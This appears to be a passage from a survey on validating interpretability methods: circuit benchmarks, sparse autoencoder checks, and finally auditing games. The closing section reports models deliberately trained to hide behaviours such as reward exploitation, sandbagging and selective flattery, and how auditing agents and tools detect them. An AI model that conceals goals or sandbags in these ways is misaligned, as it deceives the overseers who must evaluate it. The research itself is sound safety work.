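An earlier method used only the first and third steps, which isn't enough. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 and its assigned component does so, but one spare component adds x and another subtracts it. The network gets every answer right and passes every test of the assigned component, but replacing either spare component changes the output. Gupta and colleagues found that spare components affected the output in networks trained without the second step.

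The resulting weights look fairly natural. On one task, the measured distance between their distribution and that of an ordinary trained network's weights was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network.

The intended circuits are less certain than the source code, however. In the 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues studied most closely, replacing a component outside the intended circuit with its average had almost no effect. But in one of those networks, half of these components changed at least 75% of answers when set to zero (zero ablation). Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely correct, but point out that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

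Replacing all the spare components with their averages at once reduced accuracy more, and the networks then scored between 0% and 100%. The network that scored 0% outputs numbers, and an error of 0.05 counted as wrong. Allowing errors of up to 0.25 raised its accuracy to 84%. The training method may also have contributed to the lower scores. It changed only one spare component at a time, so the others could have learned to act as backups. To discourage this, 69 networks added later were trained with random groups of spare components replaced together.

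### Solving a trained network by hand

The modular addition network from the first section is the standard example of a network whose mechanism people have worked out by hand. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and return the remainder after dividing the sum by 113.

On an ordinary clock, 9 + 5 means turning 270° and then another 150°. The total is 420°, the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does something similar with several waves of different frequencies. For a frequency w and inputs a and b, it uses the identity

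cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

The network then adds cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct, to the score of each possible answer c. A wave that completes one turn over the 113 numbers gives the neighbouring answers 0.998, so it barely separates them from the correct one. A wave with 50 turns gives the neighbours −0.94, but it gives 0.994 to an answer nine places away. Only the correct answer scores high on every wave, so it has the highest total when several waves are added.

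Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights and activations. Removing the few frequencies the network relied on ruined its performance, while removing the others did no harm. This is a much more detailed test than showing that a set of components is sufficient. But in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that similar small networks can learn a different algorithm for the same task, so researchers can't assume a new network has the same mechanism.

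### Training with very few connections

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all weights to be zero. For each of several tasks, they then replaced as many activations as possible with their averages while keeping performance acceptable.

One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark, and a person can follow every step. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

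The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar prediction error, but the sparse models needed far more computation to train. Their answer key is also the weakest of the four because it depends on ablation, with the weaknesses of any ablation test. Even if a circuit is correct, an ordinary model may solve the same task differently.

### Scoring a circuit against the answer key

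Suppose a network has 200 connections, or edges, and 20 of them form the true circuit. A method returns 16 edges, and 12 of them are correct.

precision = 12 / 16 = 0.75

recall = 12 / 20 = 0.6

A less strict cutoff might return 40 edges, 18 of them correct. Recall rises to 0.9, but precision falls to 0.45. Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to avoid depending on one cutoff. This is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

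Gupta and colleagues used AUROC to compare five methods on the 16 InterpBench networks. ACDC tests edges by intervention and removes those that have little effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, and EAP-IG refines the estimates by averaging gradients over several points. The other two methods are versions of subnetwork probing, which learns which components or which edges can be switched off.

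| Method compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.54 | 0.028 |

Earlier comparisons had not clearly separated ACDC from subnetwork probing, so testing on networks with known mechanisms helped. But five methods allow ten pairwise comparisons. A Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.005, and ACDC's advantage over the edge version of subnetwork probing is then no longer significant. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but sixteen networks are too few to show that, since a real difference could easily go undetected.

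EAP's poor result may partly be an artefact of how the networks were trained. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed all the replacement tests on held-out inputs.

### MIB and its two tracks

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, mainly compares methods on ordinary language models, the largest with 8 billion weights. Nobody knows the full mechanisms of these models, so most of the benchmark's scores measure the effects of interventions.

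In the *circuit localization* track, each method provides circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. For each size, the benchmark calculates

f = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit),

where each term is a logit difference. One score, CPR, is the area under the curve of f across circuit sizes. Higher is better, so CPR rewards circuits that do the task well. The other, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1. Lower is better, because CMD rewards circuits that match the full model, including its weaknesses. A circuit with f = 2 does very well on CPR but is as bad as an empty circuit on CMD.

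EAP-IG was the strongest method in the original comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight later methods from three teams. Averaging the scores of several methods raised CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. Discarding edges whose estimated effects change sign between samples gave some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 this method had a CMD of 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for a version of EAP-IG. Results are missing for many combinations of method and model, and Arad and colleagues see no clear winner.

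*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares RelP, which Li and Subramani also used, with baselines from the original benchmark paper. RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. The shared-task entries weren't among the baselines, so the comparison doesn't show whether RelP beats them.

The benchmark also includes an InterpBench network whose circuit is known. On this network, plain EAP with mean ablation scored 0.78, higher than the 0.71 for the version of EAP-IG that averages gradients over inputs. The order was reversed on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, where EAP-IG had a much better CMD (0.03 against 0.29; lower is better). One artificial network isn't enough to overturn the other results, but the result here is consistent with the finding by Geng and colleagues that faithfulness scores can favor the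 worse circuit. The shared-task table has no results on this network for the new methods.

The *causal variable localization* track tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable, such as the continent of a city. The leading original method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation of the activation space and looks for the variable along a few of the new axes. To test it, researchers take the prompt "Paris is on the continent of" and replace the values on those axes with values from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should answer "Asia". If the prompt is instead about the language spoken in Paris, the same replacement should leave the answer unchanged.

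In Llama 3.1, DAS produced the expected output in 75% of tests for continents, 58% for countries and 63% for languages, averaged over layers. A later method that adds a non-linear step reached 84%, 70% and 72%, but it did no better than DAS at finding the "carry the one" step in addition. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't contain. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with large probes, and the higher scores need a similar control before they count as progress.

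### Explaining the components

A method can find the right components without showing what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark built from 84 InterpBench circuits. It gives each of 163 components a short description and one of five role tags, based on the circuits' source programs. For example, a "mapper" transforms values, and an "aggregator" combines information from several positions.

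Their agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It inspects a component, proposes a role, tests the proposal by intervention and tries again if the test fails. They ran it with four language models:

| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
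| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. The circuits contain 120 MLPs and 43 attention components, and the tag counts suggest that three tags apply only to MLPs and two only to attention. If so, labeling every MLP a mapper and every attention component an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%), without examining any activations.

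Correct descriptions of the whole task are also weak evidence. Khan and colleagues gave 31 circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model as their own agent. Claude Code identified the task as often as their agent did, but ran an intervention for only 15 circuits. For four others, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. The component descriptions are harder to guess, and the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

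### Checking attribution scores

Methods that score the parts of an input, such as saliency maps, can be checked against a list of correct scores. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand so that they could derive such scores. Each network tests one kind of behaviour. The simplest returns a weighted sum, where an input's contribution is its weight times its value. All seven methods they tried had almost no error on this network.

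In a harder case, one input cancels another. The cancellation pushes some gradients to zero, so gradient-based methods can miss both inputs. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for Shapley value sampling, which tries many combinations of inputs. On networks trained on the same task, the errors were 0.060 for Integrated Gradients and 0.068 for Shapley value sampling. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients become zero.

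These tests can also catch programming errors. A widely used implementation of the DeepLIFT method had an average error of 62.9 on a network where the error should have been zero. Lee and colleagues traced this to a step that differed from the description in the original paper, and correcting it reduced the error to zero. On a deployed model, a user could easily have mistaken the faulty scores for a fact about the model.

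### A microprocessor under the microscope

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor at every moment, which is far better data than anyone has for a brain.

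They first disabled each of 3,510 transistors in turn. Of these, 1,565 made no difference to any of the three games, 1,560 stopped all three, and the remaining 385 affected only one or two. A transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* performs some simple operation that the other two games happen not to need, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that it is responsible for that game.

Other analyses also gave results familiar from neuroscience. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, like that of neurons tuned to a stimulus. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms resembling those in brain recordings. When Jonas and Kording reduced the whole recording to a few patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. The clock and this signal are real parts of the design, but knowing what to look for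 helped. The analyses did not show how the chip combines transistors into adders and registers, or how it carries out instructions.

One objection is that results from a chip may not generalise to brains. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be careful about this, since brains are noisy, highly parallel and evolved, and a neuron has many more inputs than a transistor. Another objection is that the games were a bad choice of behaviour because they share most of the chip's basic operations. Programs that only add or only copy numbers might have led to the adder much sooner. Neuroscientists also usually use the results of standard analyses to design better experiments, rather than just applying one analysis after another.

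The second objection seems the strongest, but it also applies to interpretability. Researchers choose tasks such as completing names or comparing years because people recognise them as tasks, but the network's computation may not be divided that way. Li and Subramani found overlap between circuits for different tasks, which is consistent with this possibility.

### From known networks to unknown ones

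Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Their argument is usually reasonable because its networks are tiny and each does a single task, but it doesn't hold when a network is artificial in a way that harms the method. The very small gradients in InterpBench may have hurt EAP, and the hand-built cancellation network made gradient methods look worse than they did on trained networks. Before rejecting a method, it is worth testing it on an ordinary network trained for the same task.

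Success on an easy case supports much less. It shows that the method can recover this kind of mechanism, and gives an error rate for similar networks. In a larger network, a greater share of the edges it returns may be wrong, even if it remains just as good at telling true edges from false ones. In the scoring example, the method found 12 of the 20 true edges (60%) and wrongly included 4 of the 180 false ones (2.2%). Suppose a larger network has a million edges, of which only 1,000 belong to the circuit. At the same rates, the method would return 600 true edges and about 22,200 false ones, so precision would fall from 75% to under 3%.

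ACDC may also become less accurate as networks become more realistic, since it generally did at least as well on compiled networks as on the more natural InterpBench versions.

The ranking of methods can also differ between a benchmark and an ordinary language model. Khan and colleagues worked out reference descriptions by hand for the ten components of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, then tried their agent on it. Claude described eight components correctly, GPT-5.4 six, and Gemini only one, although Gemini had written the best descriptions on AgenticInterpBench. Gemini often treated a component as a cause of the answer because its activations correlated with the answer. Ten components are too few to rank the three models reliably, but someone who had chosen Gemini for its benchmark score would have received mostly wrong descriptions of this circuit.

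There is more reason to trust a method on a network whose mechanism is unknown if it has stayed accurate on a series of known networks that are increasingly large, perform more tasks and are trained more naturally. InterpBench covers only the beginning of such a series. Its networks have so few features that Gupta and colleagues didn't use them to test sparse autoencoders.

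## Sparse autoencoders taken through the tests

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features in a network without choosing those features in advance. SAEs are a useful full example because researchers have put them through versions of most of the checks described so far, and have then evaluated some of those checks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE receives one activation x at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, this is a list of 2,304 numbers for each token at each layer. The encoder calculates how active each latent is, and the decoder uses these values to rebuild the activation:

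z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here zᵢ is the activity of latent i, dᵢ is its direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training sets the directions, the weights in the matrix E, and the offsets b and c. The function f sets most of the activities to zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents for this model, 32 for every number in the activation. In their main comparison, about 160 latents were active on an average token.

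In the standard design, training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. The sum is a penalty that keeps most latents inactive, and researchers choose its weight λ. Newer designs control the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps only the k most active latents for each token. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs are also trained to reconstruct the activation from the first part of their dictionary alone, which encourages general features to form there.

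The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean activation‖²)

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean. For example, if activations lie at an average squared distance of 100 from their mean and 29 from their reconstructions, the explained variance is 0.71.

Neither the error nor the penalty depends on whether a latent means anything. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions of length 1 for "French" and "legal text", and nearly all the French in the SAE's training text is legal. When both features are active at strength 1, two separate latents reconstruct the activation perfectly, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them also reconstructs it perfectly, with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. Because this penalty is lower, the SAE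 may learn "French legal text" and have no latent for French.

### SAEs trained on random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) ran a null control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The researchers trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on versions with random weights. Some random versions were the models' checkpoints from before training. For others, they redrew the weights at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, and either kept the learned word vectors or redrew those too. They also replaced each occurrence of a token with a new random vector, so that the trained model received no information about the text.

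They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model write a label for each one. They then gave the same model passages with some tokens marked and had it use the label to predict whether those tokens activate the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the scores for noise were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

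Many of the labels for the random networks were probably correct. Since tokens remain distinguishable in a random network, an SAE can find a latent that is active only on "bank", which is easy to label. To measure how specific the latents were to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. Entropy is zero if all the activity is on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random models.

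Such structure can survive random weights. If the input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change from D to WD, but the same few features are still active, and an SAE can still be trained to find them. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In toy experiments, random non-linear layers even made data easier to describe with few latents, but Heap and colleagues don't claim to know which effect dominates in transformers.

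The study's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The revised title shifts the criticism from SAEs to the scores, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones. They cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A useful chess concept like a knight fork doesn't correspond to any single token, so less information about it carries over from the input to a random network's activations.

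### Recovering features that researchers put there

To test whether SAEs recover the right features, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and about 20 were active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real model. They then looked for the latent closest to each true feature by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

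| | All features equally common | Some features much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| Recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |
| Explained variance of those three | About 0.67 | About 0.71 |

When the features were equally common, only three of the 3,200 had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to any BatchTopK latent. TopK found nearly all of them, so the data contained enough information for the other designs, which failed, to do the same. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

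The 7% to 9% of features that these SAEs recovered were almost all among the most common. The probability that a feature was active ranged from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. With this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore describe much of what usually happens in a network while missing most of its features. This may be good enough for a general overview, but a safety reviewer is often looking for something rare, which such an SAE could miss.

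The artificial features were also independent of each other, unlike most concepts in language. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is more realistic.

The synthetic model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others depend on a parent feature, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

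Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how well each latent predicts when its matching feature is active, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while logistic regression, a standard classifier trained on labelled examples, averaged 0.974. Another design, Matching Pursuit, gave the best reconstructions, so anyone choosing an SAE by explained variance would have picked it, but it was poor at recovering features. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved even though it recovered the features less well.

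The two studies' results for Matryoshka conflict. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst. They measured recovery differently from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test TopK. In both studies, good reconstruction was weak evidence of recovery, but the results don't settle which design to use.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

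Nobody can count the recovered features in a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared fully trained SAEs with versions that could learn only in part:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents keep random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** Random weights determine which inputs activate each latent. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

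In the paper's main results, the partly frozen versions scored close to the fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can use a latent's label to tell passages that activate the latent from random ones. Probing tests whether the single most informative latent can identify a concept such as a profession. Editing resembles MIB's test with Paris and Tokyo, except that the researchers swap latents.

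These figures don't all come from the same frozen version. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No frozen version matched full training on everything. Across two language models and several settings, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. There may also be real differences in some of the remaining comparisons that three seeds were too few to detect. But the gaps are much smaller than most users of these scores would expect.

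The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 to any given feature. But a latent that moves to 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times the feature's direction keeps the required similarity of 0.8 to its start and reaches a similarity of 0.6 to the feature, about 30 times the typical random value. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the rule makes it practically impossible for a latent to line up exactly with a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough for a good score. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, the probing score fell only slightly further, to 0.64, and the editing score fell to 0.68.

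A completely random SAE gives a cleaner comparison. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, randomised all the weights of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and adjusted only the threshold, so that the usual number of latents was active. He also made a version that kept the original encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents.

| | Original | Shuffled directions | All weights random |
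|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Interpretability of labels | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

All three scores fell when everything was random, so they respond to training, but they are much worse at distinguishing partial from full training. Probing and labelling use only the encoder, so they gave the same results for the shuffled version, even though every latent had the wrong direction. A good label score is therefore no evidence that adding a latent's direction to an activation will have the effect its label suggests.

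Ties between frozen and trained SAEs can also mean that a test isn't working. In a later layer of Gemma 2 2B, fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 on editing and the frozen versions scored 0.49 to 0.51. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would also score about 0.5. We can therefore learn little about any of the SAEs from this test at that layer.

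Frozen versions of TopK also stayed competitive on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage on artificial data does not carry over. But they had just argued that these scores can't establish whether an SAE has found the right features, so the scores aren't evidence that TopK failed to find them.

They recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design, using several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap separately for each score. Training each SAE takes about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so most research groups can do this.

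### Testing the tests

The probing and editing tests come from SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin, who helped develop it, audited six of its tests. He first ran each one five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the results had to come from the test.

If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of s√2. With only five runs, a 95% test multiplies this by 2.78, so the smallest reliable difference is

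2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Interpretability of labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

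Suppose one SAE scores 0.35 and another 0.41 on spurious correlation removal with 500 latents. The difference is 0.06, less than 0.086, so a single run of each doesn't show which SAE would score higher on average. If the researchers run the test three times on each SAE and average the scores, the threshold falls to

2.78 × √(2/3) × 0.022 = 0.050.

If the averages are still 0.35 and 0.41, the difference is now reliable. (Chanin's text gives a lower threshold for three runs, but the one used here follows from his formula.) But repeating the test doesn't show whether the better design would do better again after retraining. To test that, the researchers would have to train each SAE with several seeds.

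Even when the difference between two SAEs on this test is reliable, the higher score may belong to the worse one. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one that learned to recognise professions from texts in which all the doctors are men. Researchers switch off the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin ran a version of the test on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, so he could measure each SAE's true quality by how closely its latents matched them. With 10 latents switched off, the standard setting, scores had a rank correlation of +0.65 with true quality. With 500, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. The SAE that scored 0.41 in the example above might well be the worse one.

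The standard setting also had problems. A perfect SAE, built from the known features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. One likely reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so switching off ten also removes unrelated features. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores of two of four SAEs fell during training.

The other test that failed, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether probes for other professions keep working. At the standard setting, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality. With 50 or more latents switched off, scores declined during training for all four SAEs. Chanin advises against using either test.

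Probing did better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts the SAEs could be expected to cover. The version with 113 datasets was the most reliable test overall. But probing accuracy hit a ceiling with 16 latents, exceeding 99% on single features for almost every SAE even though their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ much less than these. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. On several other tests, a different variant won with each seed, so a small improvement from one training run on such a test is very weak evidence of a better SAE.

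In the audit, Chanin could not compare the labelling and editing tests with known features, because those tests require real text or a real language model. The results for spurious correlation removal depended on the artificial data. In groups of five SAEs, the correlation at the standard setting ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 as he varied how often and how strongly the features were active.

### Simpler methods and repeated runs

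SAEs have also been compared with methods that need much less compute. Chanin summarises three comparisons from 2025, all unfavourable to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression, including when data were scarce, labels contained errors or the test data differed from the training data. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, SAEs did worse than both a written instruction in the prompt and the difference between average activations, the method Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly poor results on a safety-related probing task and announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

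These results matter most to people who already know what they are looking for. Someone who wants to detect French text, for example, can collect examples of French and train a classifier on them. The SynthSAEBench result is also most relevant to such people, because logistic regression did better than SAEs but needed labels for every feature. SAEs receive no labels, so their lower score is less surprising, but a user who already has labels still has reason to choose logistic regression.

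Dictionaries also vary between training runs. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. The unshared features could still be real if the model has far more features than an SAE has latents, since each SAE could find a different set. But with so little overlap, no single dictionary can be treated as the definitive list of a model's features. A feature that appears with several seeds deserves more confidence, though it could also recur because the SAEs share a bias, such as a tendency to merge concepts that often occur together in the training text.

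SAE results also depend on the data and the task. Korznikov and colleagues cite studies in which SAE features generalised poorly to new tasks and settings, and others in which results were highly sensitive to training settings. In the example with French legal text, an SAE trained on more varied French would be more likely to learn a separate latent for the language.

### Using SAEs to suggest hypotheses

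The best remaining case for SAEs is that they can suggest things to test that nobody had thought of, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 that earlier work had missed.

A hypothesis suggested by an SAE can be useful even if it is unreliable. For example, if a latent labelled "questions about medication" is active just before a model refuses to answer, a researcher can write new questions about medication, compare their refusal rate with that of similar questions on other subjects, train an ordinary probe on the new examples, and intervene on the probe's direction. The researcher loses some time if the label is wrong, but if it is right, the evidence comes from these later tests and the SAE's poor reproducibility no longer matters much.

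Finding no suspicious latent is weak evidence that a model is safe, because an SAE that misses most rare features can easily lack a latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

None of the six tests in Chanin's audit measures whether SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses. A direct test would count how many of an SAE's suggestions are confirmed by independent checks, and compare this with how many confirmed hypotheses a researcher gets in the same time by reading the model's outputs or asking another language model for ideas.

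## Finding behaviour that was planted on purpose

Auditing games come close to the test that SAEs still lack. A red team trains a model to behave in some undesirable way and to hide it, and a blue team has to find out what is wrong with the model. Because the red team knows the answer, researchers can compare how often blue teams succeed with and without a particular tool.

The answer key differs from InterpBench's because the red team knows what its model organism does but not how the weights produce the behaviour. A game can therefore show that a tool helps someone do a task, the last claim on the ladder, without showing that the tool describes the mechanism correctly. For example, a latent labelled "AI regulation" may lead an auditor to the right topic even if switching it off would not change the model's behaviour.

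### The first games, played by people

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the system that scores answers during training, and to hide this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the goal. With only four results, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and it is hard to tell which tools helped.

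A team can't play the same auditing game twice, because it knows the answer after the first round. This limited Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They gave one blue team ten models and asked which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. They stress that results from one team can't provide a detection rate. SAEs and probes showed promise only after the team had learned which models were sandbagging, which is much weaker evidence than identifying those models without knowing the answers.

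Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. In one example, an agent used an interpretability tool and hypothesised that a model recommends bottled water too often. It then asked for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the model's reply recommended packing bottled water. In the original game, a single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Four independent attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so much of the improvement could come from more attempts. A fair comparison between tools has to allow the same number of attempts with each. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on a new game.

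### AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 models to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, a large open language model, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the situation. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

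Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on example conversations or on 40,000 synthetic documents describing the behaviour. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour. According to the researchers' blog post, models trained on documents did so for about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations for about 9%. The researchers then used two methods to train the models to conceal the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used answers that don't reveal it, while KTO also penalised answers that do. KTO reduced the rate to about 2% for models trained on documents and 1% for models trained on conversations. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting and two ways of concealing them gave 56 models.

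The auditor is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in most experiments it also gets one extra tool. At the end it lists ten possible behaviours, and the run counts as a success if another language model finds the right one on the list. The agent investigates every model 16 times with each tool. The simplest measure of a tool's value is its uplift:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

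| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| None | 35.5% | 0 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

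The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. Text completion removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and prefilling makes it begin its answer with chosen words. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes many varied prompts and the agent receives all the results.

The five tools that use the model's internals were two kinds of steering, SAEs, activation oracles (language models that answer questions about activations) and the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last one to show which tokens it favours. These tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models trained with documents and SFT, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 points on models trained with KTO.

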